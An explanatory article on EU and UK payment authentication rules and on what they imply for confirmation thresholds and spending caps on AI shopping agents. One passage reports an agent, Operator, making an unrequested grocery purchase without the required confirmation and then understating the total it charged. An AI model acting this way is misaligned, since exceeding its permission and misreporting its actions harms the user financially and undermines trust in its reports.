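# Payment authentication thresholds as a model for agent spending confirmations

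## How a payment is approved and what changes when an agent buys

A payment authentication threshold is an amount below which a bank may approve a payment without checking again that the payer is the account holder. For example, a shopper may be able to tap a card for a coffee but have to enter a PIN for a larger bill. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, these thresholds are exceptions to strong customer authentication, a general rule that requires payers to prove their identity with two of three factors: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which sets the technical standards for the rule, bases the exceptions on risk, amount, recurrence and payment channel.

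AI agents, software that chooses and makes purchases for a user, raise a question that looks much the same. Above what amount should the agent stop and get the user's approval? Banks have worked on their version of this problem for years, so they are a natural place to look for an answer. Whether their answer carries over to agents depends on what the bank's check does, which is easiest to see by following a single payment.

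### One purchase, from click to settlement

A $40 grocery order on a shop's website involves three parties besides the buyer and the shop (the merchant). The issuer is the bank or company that provides the buyer's card. The acquirer is the bank or other firm that signs the shop up to take cards and handles its card payments. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, sits between them and writes the rules that both must follow. The network typically has contracts with issuers and acquirers but not with buyers or shops, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025), a study by the UK authority for payment networks. People in the UK made an estimated 29.1 billion card payments in 2023, worth £985 billion, according to the same study. That works out at about £34 each, so most of the payments any checking rule has to deal with are small.

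The Payment Systems Regulator's earlier study, *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021), describes the sequence. When the buyer clicks "pay", software called a payment gateway captures the card details and sends them to the acquirer. The acquirer sends a request through the card network to the issuer. The issuer decides whether to approve the payment, checking among other things that the buyer has enough money and that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen. Its answer returns along the same route, and the sale goes ahead or stops. Another company, the payment processor, often handles the technical connection to the network. The consultancy TSG notes in its glossary that a processor may also be an acquirer, which is one reason descriptions of the chain differ in the number of links.

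The money moves later. The acquirer sends its shops' card payments to the network in batches through the day. It receives the funds from the issuer, minus fees, and pays the shop, usually one or more days after the sale. The issuer takes the $40 from the buyer's account.

In some cases the issuer also checks who is making the payment. In a physical shop, the buyer enters a PIN. Online, the usual tool is 3-D Secure, a messaging standard that lets buyers prove their identity to the card issuer during checkout, for instance by approving a prompt in the bank's app. The buyer then has nothing left to do. Verifi's *Chargebacks & Disputes FAQ*, a guide for merchants from a Visa company, divides an online payment into card authorisation and settlement, and says the customer directly takes part only in authorisation. The system can therefore learn what the buyer wants only when the buyer clicks to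 approve the payment.

### Four questions behind one click

That click settles several matters together, and they are worth pulling apart.

- **Authentication:** is this the account holder?
- **Authorisation:** did the account holder permit this payment?
- **Intent:** is this purchase what they wanted?
- **Funds:** is there money for it?

Card companies use "authorisation" to mean the issuer's agreement to a charge, but under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The legal sense is the one that matters for agents, so the issuer's agreement is better called "approval". An issuer can approve a payment that the payer never authorised, as happens whenever a thief's purchase goes through.

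When a person shops, the system rarely has to separate identity from permission. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, authentication is meant to establish both that the cardholder is the card's legitimate user and that they have consented to the transfer. In the European Commission's standards, consent follows from identity: the procedure should ensure that the user is legitimate "and therefore is giving consent". That inference is reasonable for a human at a checkout, because someone who has filled a basket, seen the total and entered a code has very probably agreed to pay. For remote payments, the standards also tie the check to the amount and payee that the payer specified, so a code for a $40 payment to the grocer cannot be used for a $400 payment to someone else. If the final amount is unknown, the check is tied to the maximum the payer has consented to.

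No step in this chain checks whether the buyer meant to order six onions or six bags of onions. The issuer has never needed to check, because the person who wanted the onions also filled the basket, so any mistake at checkout was the buyer's own.

### What an agent disturbs

Suppose a household tells an agent to reorder its groceries every Friday from the usual shop, using a saved card. One Friday the usual coffee is out of stock. The agent substitutes a catering-size tin, and the bill comes to $120 instead of the normal $60.

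The issuer still compares the $120 with the balance. Authentication changes, mainly in its timing. The card is genuine and its owner saved it, but nobody is there on Friday to approve a prompt or give a fingerprint, and the agent now sets the amount. David Tilbury, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, thinks it is unsettled whose identity should be checked, "the consumer's or the agent's delegated authority". But he sees ways to comply under current rules, such as checking the consumer once, when they first set up the agent.

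When an agent buys, whether a payment is authorised depends on how the household's instruction is interpreted. If the household told the agent to "reorder the groceries" from a particular shop, the instruction covers a tin of coffee. The law has room for general permissions like this. *Article 64 Consent and withdrawal of consent*, published by the legal information service Better Regulation, allows consent to a series of payments as well as to a single one. It does not settle whether the household's instruction also covers a catering-size tin.

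Intent is weakened most, because an agent now fills the basket instead of the buyer. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes this as a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". It stresses that payment networks follow fixed rules and give the same result every time, while the language models behind agents sample their output from probabilities, so the same instruction can produce different results. The household could give the same order on two Fridays and receive different baskets, and the issuer would process both without noticing anything odd.

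A purchase can pass every check that the payment system performs even when the cardholder neither permitted nor wanted it. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts, which held his saved cards. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, for a total of $31.43. It then reported the total as $19.68. The card was genuine, the login was Fowler's own and the money was there, but he had asked only for a search and had neither permitted nor wanted a purchase. He learned of it from his card company's alert. Operator is an old system and its error rate is little evidence about current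 agents, but the payment system's checks could miss the same problem with a newer one.

An agent can also have permission to buy something the customer did not intend. In Electronic Payments International, João Moura, who runs the fraud-detection company Fraudio, gives the example of an agent told to find a flight for less than €500. It might meet the price limit but book an awkward route, an unfamiliar seller or extras that the customer did not expect, leaving the customer unhappy. Moura has a commercial interest in arguing that payment firms need more fraud detection, but his distinction between permission and intent holds whether or not they do. A good identity check can catch a thief using a stolen card, but not an unwanted purchase made for the real cardholder.

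The documentation for AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, says existing payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Without that human, it says, nobody can readily establish whether the user gave the agent authority for this purchase, whether the request reflects what the user wanted, or who is responsible for a mistake. AP2's remedy is a digitally signed record of the user's permission. In July 2026 HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* acknowledged that the UK's payment rules predate the development of AI and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026).

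### A limit that asks and a limit that refuses

An agent can involve the user again by asking before it pays, but Tilbury observes that an agent which seeks confirmation for every small action has recreated the manual checkout. The designer therefore picks a confirmation threshold, the amount above which the agent must ask the user. This is easily confused with a spending cap, which is the amount above which the payment fails whether or not anyone is asked.

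Suppose an agent has a confirmation threshold of $50 and a cap of $200 per purchase. It can make a $40 purchase without asking, and the user may only be told afterwards, if at all. For a $120 purchase, it asks first and pays only if the user approves. A $250 purchase fails even if the user wants the item, so the user would have to raise the cap or buy it without the agent.

A threshold only helps if the user considers each request before answering, and a user who approves everything has in effect no threshold. A cap works even when the user isn't paying attention, but it also blocks a sensible $250 purchase. Neither limits total spending if it applies to one purchase at a time. Five $40 orders, for example, come to $200 without triggering a confirmation or a refusal.

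Banks use both thresholds and caps. Payers must authenticate payments above a certain amount, and a credit card's borrowing limit works as a cap. But at a bank's threshold payers prove their identity, in a check tied to the amount and payee, while at an agent's threshold they decide whether to approve the purchase itself.

How well a limit works also depends on who applies it. An issuer can enforce a limit without the payer's cooperation, but a limit that exists only as an instruction to the agent works only if the agent follows it. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, which amounts to a threshold of zero dollars. Operator bought the eggs without confirmation, and OpenAI said it was looking into why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

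### The argument for borrowing from banking

People delegated spending before AI, and Moura gives the examples of corporate cards with spending policies and accounts that parents control for their children. An article in Open Banker argues more generally that the concepts needed for agents already exist, and that authentication, authorisation and accountability can carry over from payment system design. Applied to spending confirmations, the argument is that banks have learned how to decide which payments need a check, and that designers of agents can copy the method and perhaps even the thresholds. This argument rests on five premises.

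1. **The amount limits the loss from one wrong payment.** One of the exceptions in the European Commission's standards covers online purchases of low value, and the standards call for extra caution in setting its threshold because the buyer is not physically present. With a $50 threshold, likewise, a single purchase that the agent makes without asking can cost the user at most $50.

2. **Running totals limit the sum of small losses.** For contactless payments the standards also take account of how many payments in a row have skipped the check, or how much they add up to. An agent could keep the same tally and ask once its unconfirmed purchases reach, say, $150, however small the next one is.

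3. **Measured error rates show when to tighten the limit.** Payment providers that use the exceptions must monitor their fraud rates, and the largest amount that may pass on the strength of a risk score is supposed to correspond to a very low rate of fraud. For agents, the share of unconfirmed purchases that users reject or send back might play the same part.

4. **Whoever skips the check bears the loss.** A payment provider may always choose to authenticate a payment that qualifies for an exception, so skipping is its own decision. If it also pays when that decision turns out badly, it has a reason to set the limit with care. The counterpart would be a company that lets its agent buy without asking and refunds the mistakes.

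5. **The check tests the thing that can go wrong.** A bank worries that somebody other than the account holder is paying, and it tests for exactly that. An agent's question to the user would have to be as well matched to the agent's own errors, so that a person who sees "$120, usual grocer" has a fair chance of spotting the catering-size tin.

The premises about single amounts and running totals concern money that the agent spends without asking, so they could hold even if asking the user above the threshold were useless. The premises about error rates and liability concern where to put the threshold and who has a motive to put it in the right place. When a purchase is above the threshold but within the cap, the user's protection depends on the last premise.

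## Fixed amounts, running totals and velocity limits

A limit on single payments does not stop a series of small ones, so EU rules pair it with a cumulative limit. A payment may skip strong customer authentication only if it is small and the payer has not made too many unauthenticated payments, or spent too much through them, since last proving their identity.

The European Commission's technical standards contain two exemptions of this kind. Under Article 16, a remote payment of up to €30, such as an online purchase, may go through without the check if the payer's earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Article 11 sets the corresponding limits for contactless payments in shops at €50, €150 and five payments.

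The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has since changed the figures. For remote payments, the FCA's *Exemptions from strong customer authentication* (2021) sets limits of £25 per payment, £85 in total and five payments in a row. The UK had its own higher limits for contactless payments until March 2026 and now has none.

| Exemption | Single payment | Running total | Number of payments |
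|---|---|---|---|
| EU, remote | €30 | €100 | 5 |
| EU, contactless | €50 | €150 | 5 |
| UK, remote | £25 | £85 | 5 |
| UK, contactless, before 19 March 2026 | £100 | £300 | 5 |
| UK, contactless, since 19 March 2026 | no fixed figure | no fixed figure | no fixed figure |

The standards join the running total and the number of payments with "or", and banks were unsure what that meant. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted the standards, told one bank in *Contactless payments at point of sale* that a provider may use either counter. If the provider counts payments, a customer can spend more than €100 online without a check, provided they do it in five or fewer payments. Using the running total instead lets the customer make more than five payments if they are small enough. The EBA suggests that providers choose one counter at the start, because switching between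 them could confuse customers.

### A run of €28 payments

Suppose a shopper has just authenticated a payment and then buys something online for €28 every day. Each purchase is below €30, so only the counter can trigger a check.

The running total in Article 16 counts only *previous* payments, so more than €100 can go through before the shopper has to authenticate. At the fourth payment, the previous three come to €84, so the fourth may go through without authentication. At the fifth, the previous four come to €112, which is over the €100 limit, and the shopper has to authenticate.

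The other counter works the same way. At the sixth payment, the shopper has made five earlier ones, which does not exceed the limit of five, so the sixth may also pass without a check. The check falls on the seventh payment, after the shopper has spent €168.

The EBA's answers suggest an earlier check. Replying to a Spanish payment processor, the EBA's *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption* states that the standards do not specify how to use the counters, but that a provider that decides payment by payment must watch both and authenticate the payer as soon as the payments reach either limit. Five payments reach a limit of five, so the sixth needs a check. For the running total, the EBA's answer to the bank describes a series of unchecked payments whose sum stays below the limit. Four payments of €28 total €112, which exceeds the €100 limit, so by that description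 the fourth needs a check.

| Counter | Literal text of Article 16 | EBA's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of €100 | Check on the fifth payment, after €112 | Check on the fourth payment, after €84 |
| Five payments | Check on the seventh payment, after €168 | Check on the sixth payment, after €140 |

The EBA's reading is clearer for the number of payments than for the running total. Neither answer discusses whether the payment in progress counts. In *Contactless transactions*, the EBA says that providers need to count only payments that have gone through, which would exclude the one the shopper is making. The fourth €28 payment might then still pass, because the shopper has spent only €84 before it. At least one provider follows the earlier check for the number of payments. Trading 212, an investment app that also issues a card, tells customers in *Why are my contactless payments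 limited* that they must verify their identity after five consecutive contactless payments.

If a provider tracks both the running total and the number of payments, the average payment size determines which limit a shopper reaches first. Shoppers who average more than roughly €20 per payment reach the €100 total first, while those who average less reach the five-payment limit.

Anyone designing a spending limit for an agent would have to settle the same detail. Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 at a time without asking, with the running total capped at $150. If the total covers only previous purchases, the agent can spend exactly $150 and then another $50, for $200 in all. If it includes the purchase in progress, unconfirmed spending stops at $150. The difference is never more than one purchase, but a user who was told the limit was $150 would reasonably expect the second version.

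A running total limits the amount spent directly, while a payment count limits only the number of transactions. A limit of five payments allows €150 to be spent if each payment is €30, but less than €5 if each is 99 cents. The running total is therefore the better model for limiting what an agent can lose through small mistakes.

### What resets the counter

Both counters reset only after a new authentication check, no matter how much time passes. Five purchases spread over a year therefore use up the allowance just as five purchases in ten minutes do.

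In a second answer, *Contactless payments at point of sale*, the EBA says the contactless counter resets when the customer next authenticates a payment in person, with or without contactless, or uses a cash machine with authentication. Authenticating an online purchase does not reset it. The EBA gives no reason, but a sensible one is that someone who inserts a card and enters the right PIN probably owns the card, and if the owner still has it, the recent taps were probably the owner's too. Approving an online payment on a phone doesn't show where the card is.

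This reasoning is weaker for online payments. A thief can copy a card number while the owner keeps the card, so both can use the number at the same time. When the owner authenticates a purchase, the online counter resets to zero, and the thief can again spend up to the limit without authenticating.

It is weaker still for an agent. A user who approves a $60 grocery order on Friday has said nothing about the three smaller orders that the agent placed earlier in the week. If that approval resets the running total, any mistakes in the earlier orders stay hidden and the agent can spend another $150. One remedy would be for the agent to list its unconfirmed purchases whenever it asks for approval, so that the user can review them before the total resets. Banks have had little need for this because they can infer something about past taps from a PIN, while an agent's developer cannot infer the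 same about past orders from a user's approval.

A counter also covers only the payments whoever keeps it can see. The contactless limits apply to each payment instrument, and the EBA treats a plastic card and its copy on a phone as separate instruments, so a customer with both has two allowances on one account. A household that gives two shopping agents the same card would have a similar problem if each agent kept its own running total.

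The issuer is better placed to keep a single total, since it sees the card's payments at every shop, while an acquirer sees only those at the shops it serves. According to the EBA's *Applicability of exemption under RTS Article 16 for payee's PSPs (acquirers)*, an acquirer may also apply the low-value exemption, but the issuer makes the final decision. If the issuer wants a check, it either authenticates the payer or, where that is not technically feasible, declines the payment. If an agent shops while its user is asleep, the purchase could therefore fail once the counter is used up, unless the user has set up some permission in advance.

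### How €10 became €30

The EBA originally proposed a limit of €10 for remote payments. In February 2017 its chairman, Andrea Enria, announced in a speech in London that the limit would rise to €30 for consumers. Finextra's *EBA to relax controversial PSD2 authentication rules* attributes the change to many complaints from the industry, which expected the stricter rule to cause more declined payments and abandoned purchases. The EBA had received 224 responses to its consultations on the payments directive, then a record, and had identified 300 separate concerns and requests for clarification in them.

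By this account, the threshold was raised to reduce the burden of asking for authentication. Finextra gives no estimate of how much fraud would get through at either figure. Enria also announced an exemption for providers that keep fraud low by analysing the risk of each payment.

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, complained in *Strong customer authentication for payments* (2017) that the €30 exemption amounted to a general exception for internet payments below that amount. It preferred the approach of another exemption, under which payers keep a list of trusted payees and go through a check when they add a new one. Applied to online shopping, this would mean a check on a first €25 payment to an unknown website but perhaps none on the tenth €25 payment to the usual grocer. This approach seems better suited to some of an agent's mistakes. A $40 order from a seller the household has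 never used deserves more attention than a $60 order from the shop it uses every week, but a threshold set between those amounts would flag only the $60 order.

Merchants found even the final version too strict. In The Paypers' *EU Commission submits final RTS on Strong Customer Authentication* (2017), Margreet Lommerts of the trade association Ecommerce Europe gave the example of a customer who buys six songs or apps for €0.99 each. The sixth would require authentication, although the customer would have spent less than €6 in total. She called such restrictions unreasonable for online purchases.

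Her example assumes that the provider counts payments and checks the sixth, as the EBA's wording suggests, although on the literal text the check would fall on the seventh. If the provider used the running total instead, the customer could buy 101 songs, for €99.99, before a check. The rule therefore lets the payment provider avoid the result she objected to, but the shop and the customer can't make that choice. Her objection does hold against a five-payment limit for agents. An agent that pays a few cents at a time for news articles or data would have to interrupt its user after every fifth purchase, over sums too small for the user to want to be asked about.

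The €30 figure came out of a 2017 argument about how much inconvenience online shoppers and merchants would put up with. It may have been a reasonable compromise, but nothing in its history makes it the right amount for an agent to spend without asking.

### The UK drops its contactless limits

Before March 2026, UK rules allowed contactless payments of up to £100 each without an authentication check. Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits* puts the accompanying limits at £300 in total or five payments in a row. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* dates the £100 limit to October 2021.

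The FCA removed all three figures on 19 March 2026, a change announced in its *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025). The UK version of Article 11 now lets a provider skip the check for any contactless payment it has identified as low risk. The provider still has to meet the general requirements for monitoring payments.

In *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*, the FCA says that firms with strong fraud controls will be able to respond better to customers' demands, inflation and new technology. Inflation each year reduces the real value of any limit written into a rule, until somebody changes it. The FCA also cites Barclays research that found almost 95% of eligible in-store card payments in 2024 were contactless. The change was one of about 50 measures to support economic growth that the FCA had outlined to the Prime Minister.

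Because of phone wallets, the £100 limit already didn't apply equally to all contactless payments. Linklaters explains that a phone wallet can authenticate its owner by fingerprint or face, so it can support larger contactless payments than a plastic card. If two shoppers tapped for the same £150 purchase, only the one with the plastic card would need to enter a PIN.

Payment amounts still matter under the FCA's new guidance. Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments FCA updates payments services approach document* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, says that providers may judge risk by the value of the payment, the running total and number of payments since the last check, and the customer's usual spending and location. Providers should monitor their contactless fraud rate, since a significant rise could mean that they are skipping checks on payments that do not qualify. The FCA also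 wants them to consider letting customers set their own limits, which many high street banks already did.

Shoppers may not have noticed much change. The FCA expected most providers to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future, and Retail Systems reported in March that banks were holding off on immediate changes. A bank that still asks for a PIN above £100 now does so by choice, and it can set a different limit if it tells its customers clearly.

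The FCA's move from a fixed amount to a judgement of risk gives only limited support for doing the same with an agent's confirmation threshold. The change applies to payments in shops, where the customer has to present a card or phone. The remote limits of £25 and £85 are still in place, and agents mostly buy online. Banks also had years of data on contactless fraud to base their judgement on, and they must still reimburse customers for unauthorised payments. The developer of a new shopping agent may have no such data and no duty to reimburse. The personal limit is the part of the UK approach that would be easiest to apply to agents, because a household knows better than a regulator what it would want to be asked about.

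### Limits per hour, day and month

Issuers also apply velocity limits, which restrict the number or total value of payments in a period, for instance ten attempts an hour or €1,000 a day, regardless of whether a payment qualifies for an exemption. A velocity limit can cover authenticated payments as well as unchecked ones, so it still works against a thief who has the PIN. Entering a PIN resets a running total, while a velocity limit frees up as older payments drop out of the period.

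If the issuer resets a €1,000 daily limit at midnight, a thief can spend €1,000 at 11.55 p.m. and another €1,000 ten minutes later. Applying the limit to spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

Limits on the number of payments are useful against card testing. Criminals who buy stolen card details in bulk do not know which cards still work, so they use software to try each one with a tiny purchase or donation. They then use the working cards for larger purchases or sell them on. These test payments are far too small to trip a threshold, but the number of attempts reveals the scheme. Criminals may also have a card number without its security code and try to guess the code. A three-digit code has 1,000 possible values, which software can run through in minutes. With a limit of ten attempts an hour, trying them all would take 100 hours. The limit has to count failed attempts, because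 nearly all the guesses fail.

A limit on each card does not catch every kind of card testing. If a criminal tries 5,000 cards once each, no single card shows anything unusual, but the shop, its acquirer or the card network may notice the burst, for example because all the attempts come from one device.

Limits on value are meant to reduce losses after a theft. A thief with a stolen card has a reason to spend quickly, before the owner notices and reports it, and often to buy things that are easy to resell, such as electronics or gift cards. A daily limit caps the loss during those hours. A monthly limit helps against slower theft, in which someone with a copied card number takes €20 every few days and the owner's authenticated purchases keep resetting the online counter.

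Under the EU payments directive, a payer and provider may agree on spending limits for a card or other payment instrument. It has been less clear whether providers may impose general limits of their own. A&O Shearman's *EBA Q&A under PSD2 on settling limits* (2025) reports that the EBA took up the question in December 2025, for daily and per-payment limits meant to reduce fraud in channels such as mobile banking.

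When a payment hits a velocity limit, the issuer may decline it, ask for an extra check or block the card until it has spoken to the customer, who may not learn why. One bank described its system to the EBA when asking what should reset the contactless counter. The bank allowed contactless payments without a PIN up to a total amount over a set number of days, with the card's chip managing part of the allowance and the bank's computers managing part. Once a customer had used up the allowance, the next tap failed with a standard message that didn't mention the limit or that the customer could still pay by inserting the card and entering a PIN.

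A person who gets an uninformative decline message will probably try the PIN anyway or take out another card. An agent may simply try again, at the same shop or a different one. Each attempt adds to the count, and a quick series of small, failed payments at several shops also looks like card testing, so an agent making legitimate purchases could get its user's card blocked. Its developer could limit the number of retries and have the agent go back to the user after a decline, even for a purchase well below the confirmation threshold.

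## Risk-based exemptions and step-up verification

EU rules let payment providers consider more than a payment's size when deciding whether to authenticate the customer. Under transaction risk analysis, a provider scores each online payment for fraud risk and may skip strong customer authentication for those that look safe, up to a maximum of €500. Each provider's maximum depends on its recent fraud rate. The premise that measured error rates can be used to decide when to tighten an agent's limit comes from this rule.

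### How a payment qualifies

Article 18 of the European Commission's technical standards sets three conditions, and a payment has to meet all of them. The provider's fraud rate must be at or below a published reference rate. The amount must be within the limit that goes with that rate. Finally, when the provider analyses the payment in real time, it must find none of six warning signs:

- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer
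- unusual information about the payer's device or software
- malware in any session of the authentication procedure
- a known fraud scenario
- an abnormal location for the payer
- a high-risk location for the payee

The provider must also give every payment a risk score. The score must account for at least the customer's past spending, the payment history of the provider's other customers, and anything abnormal about the payment compared with the customer's own history. If the provider supplied the device or software, the score must also account for where the payer and payee are.

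The standards do not say how to weight these inputs or what score is low enough, so a provider has a lot of freedom. But the standards do regulate the provider's fraud rate, which rises if it is too lenient.

A payment that shows a warning sign can't use the risk-based exemption, whatever the amount. If a customer's laptop shows signs of malware, a €35 payment from it needs step-up verification, while a €240 payment from another customer's usual phone may not.

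An agent could decide when to ask its user in a similar way. It could ask, for example, when the seller is new, when the delivery address has changed or when an item looks unlike anything the household has bought before. It would have better information than the issuer, which normally sees the shop and the total but not the individual items. The agent could therefore spot a catering-size tin of coffee in a grocery order much more easily than the issuer could.

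However, an agent that judged the catering-size tin a sensible substitute may well score it as low risk too. Banks mostly avoid this problem because whoever scores the payment didn't choose the goods. It would be closer to what banks do if a separate program scored the purchase and was given the order and the household's history, but not the agent's reasons.

### The fraud rate, quarter by quarter

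Article 19 defines the fraud rate as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. Auditors check the calculation, and supervisors can ask to see the figures and the method.

The fraud rate that determines a provider's exemption limit covers authenticated payments as well as exempt ones. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of online card payments in a quarter. It authenticates €80 million of them, with a fraud rate of 0.03%, and exempts the other €20 million, with a fraud rate of 0.16%. The fraud comes to €24,000 plus €32,000, or 0.056% of the total. That is low enough for the provider to exempt payments of up to €250, although the exempt payments on their own would not qualify for the €100 limit. Providers must record fraud separately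 for each exemption, so a supervisor can see the difference between the exempt and authenticated rates.

An agent's confirmation threshold should be based on the error rate for purchases that nobody confirmed. Users presumably catch some errors when the agent asks them, so confirmed purchases should have a lower error rate. Including them would make an agent that asked often appear safe enough to ask less.

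Under Article 20, a provider whose fraud rate exceeds the reference rate for an exemption must immediately report this to its supervisor and describe how it will bring the rate down. For payments of up to €250, the reference rate is 0.06%. If a provider's fraud rate rises to 0.08% and is still above 0.06% in the next quarter, it must stop using the exemption in that band. It can still exempt payments of up to €100, where the reference rate is 0.13%. To get the higher limit back, it needs one quarter at or below 0.06% and must give its supervisor the evidence before it starts again.

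A provider can therefore exceed the reference rate for two quarters before it loses the exemption. Some delay makes sense for banks, because a single large theft can push up one quarter's figure. It makes less sense for an agent, because its developer may replace the underlying model overnight and a bad update could affect every user on the same day. Mistaken purchases could then continue for six months before the limit was lowered.

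### What a higher limit requires

The annex to the standards gives a reference fraud rate for each maximum amount, with separate rates for cards and for credit transfers (payments from one bank account to another). The EBA's June 2017 version had the same six rates (EBA, 2017). Multiplying each maximum by its rate gives the expected fraud on a payment of that size, if the payment is as risky as the provider's average.

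| Maximum payment | Reference rate, cards | Expected fraud, cards | Reference rate, credit transfers | Expected fraud, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

A provider earns a higher limit by keeping fraud low. For cards, raising the limit from €100 to €250 requires cutting the fraud rate by a little more than half, so the expected fraud on the largest payment hardly changes. Raising it to €500 requires cutting the rate to a sixth of the €250 level, which reduces the expected fraud on the largest payment to 5 cents. The rules are evidently stricter about large losses than a constant expected loss would require, which seems sensible because the losses fall on a few payers. At a fraud rate of 0.01%, if every payment were €500, about one payer in 10,000 would have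 €500 stolen and the rest would lose nothing.

The same arithmetic works for an agent. If 2% of the money it spends without asking goes to purchases the user did not want, and the user will accept an expected loss of 15 cents per purchase, the threshold should be $7.50. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold can rise to $150. The 15 cents is taken from the table only as an example, and a household might reasonably accept more or less. The calculation also treats an unwanted purchase as a total loss, although the user may be able to return it.

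Finding the error rate is harder, because a bank can measure fraud over millions of payments, while an agent that makes five purchases a week for one household makes only 65 in 90 days. Even if all 65 were right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4.6%, by the usual statistical rule that an event not seen in *n* trials has a rate below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate was below 0.13%, the least strict of the card rates, would take about 2,300 purchases without a mistake, or nearly nine years at that pace.

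A developer with many users can pool their purchases and estimate an agent's error rate within days. But a pooled rate describes the average user, and an agent that buys groceries well for most households may do badly for one with a complicated list of allergies. The rate can also miss mistakes that users don't report. Banks learn about most theft because customers notice the missing money and complain, but a user who receives the wrong brand of coffee may drink it without complaining, and the developer would count the purchase as a success.

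### What the issuer learns at checkout

3-D Secure, the messaging standard that connects an online shop with the card issuer, gives the issuer much of the information it needs to score a payment. Suppose a shopper orders headphones for €180. Before the shop asks for the money, its software sends a message through the card network to the issuer's authentication system. Besides the card number, amount and name of the shop, the message can include:

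- the billing and delivery addresses, email address and phone number
- the age of the shopper's account with the shop, recent changes to it, and how many purchases the shopper has made there in the past six months
- whether the shop has delivered to this address before, and whether the order is a repeat or includes gift cards
- the browser's internet address, language, time zone and screen size

The shop can also say whether it wants the issuer to check the shopper, or report that a risk analysis has already taken place. This is only a preference, and the issuer makes its own decision.

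If the details match what the issuer knows about the cardholder, the issuer can confirm the payment without asking the shopper to do anything. The industry calls this a "frictionless" flow, and the shopper sees only a short pause. In the EU, the issuer normally needs an exemption to do this because the shopper has not supplied two authentication factors.

Otherwise the issuer demands step-up verification. The shopper gets a prompt in the bank's app, for example, or a one-time code to enter along with a second factor. The issuer may do this because the device is new, because the delivery address looks suspicious, or because €180 is above the limit that its fraud rate allows. If the shopper passes, the issuer returns a code that the shop attaches to its payment request, which then goes through the usual approval.

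A shop can also skip 3-D Secure and have its acquirer ask for an exemption in the payment request. If the issuer refuses the exemption, the shop has to start 3-D Secure.

When an agent places the order, some of this information still helps. The shop knows how old the account is and whether it has used the delivery address before. But the browser details now describe the machine the agent runs on, so the same order can get a different score on a different machine. If the agent runs on a server in another country, an ordinary grocery order can look like fraud with a stolen card number, and the issuer may demand a check that the agent cannot pass. If the agent works through the household's laptop, the details look normal and the issuer may not notice that an agent is involved.

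Step-up verification also depends on someone being there to respond. Newer versions of 3-D Secure let the issuer contact the cardholder separately from the checkout and give them longer to answer. This suits an agent that orders groceries overnight, provided the shop supports the feature and will hold the order until morning.

### Fraud with and without a check

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, a joint study by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB), shows how these rules have worked. It covers the six half-years from 2022 through 2024. Its figures come from payment providers across the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but they leave out Liechtenstein and a few other incomplete series.

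Fraud rose 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, but this was only about 0.002% of the money paid. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion, with a fraud rate of 0.033%. Remote payments made up about 28% of card spending by value but 83% of card fraud. Their fraud rate was 0.091%, 13 times the rate for in-person payments.

A provider with that average rate could exempt card payments of up to €100, but not up to €250. The average includes purchases from shops outside the EEA, where fraud is much higher, so providers with mostly European payments may well have lower rates. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, which is too large for the €30 exemption but within the lowest band for risk-scored payments.

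In 2024, card payments within the EEA without strong customer authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

The report also breaks down the fraud rate for unauthenticated online card payments by the reason for skipping the check:

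| Reason for skipping the check | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Payee on the payer's trusted list | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Recurring payment | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| Payment started by the merchant | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Secure corporate process | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Other | 0.18% | 0.16% |

Transaction risk analysis was the most common exemption, at around 29% of unauthenticated online card payments in 2024. Payments exempted for a low risk score had slightly less fraud per euro than those exempted for being small, even though they could be more than ten times as large. This suggests that a small amount is a fairly weak sign that a payment is safe.

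The trusted-payee exemption had the lowest fraud rate of the exemptions open to consumers, which fits BEUC's preference for lists of trusted payees. But its rate was 0.19% in the second half of 2022, almost ten times its level two years later, so it would be unwise to rely on the recent rates alone.

### Why exempt payments make a poor comparison

Providers do not choose at random which payments to exempt, so we cannot infer from the doubled fraud rate that authentication causes the difference, or that checking every payment would halve the fraud on those now unchecked.

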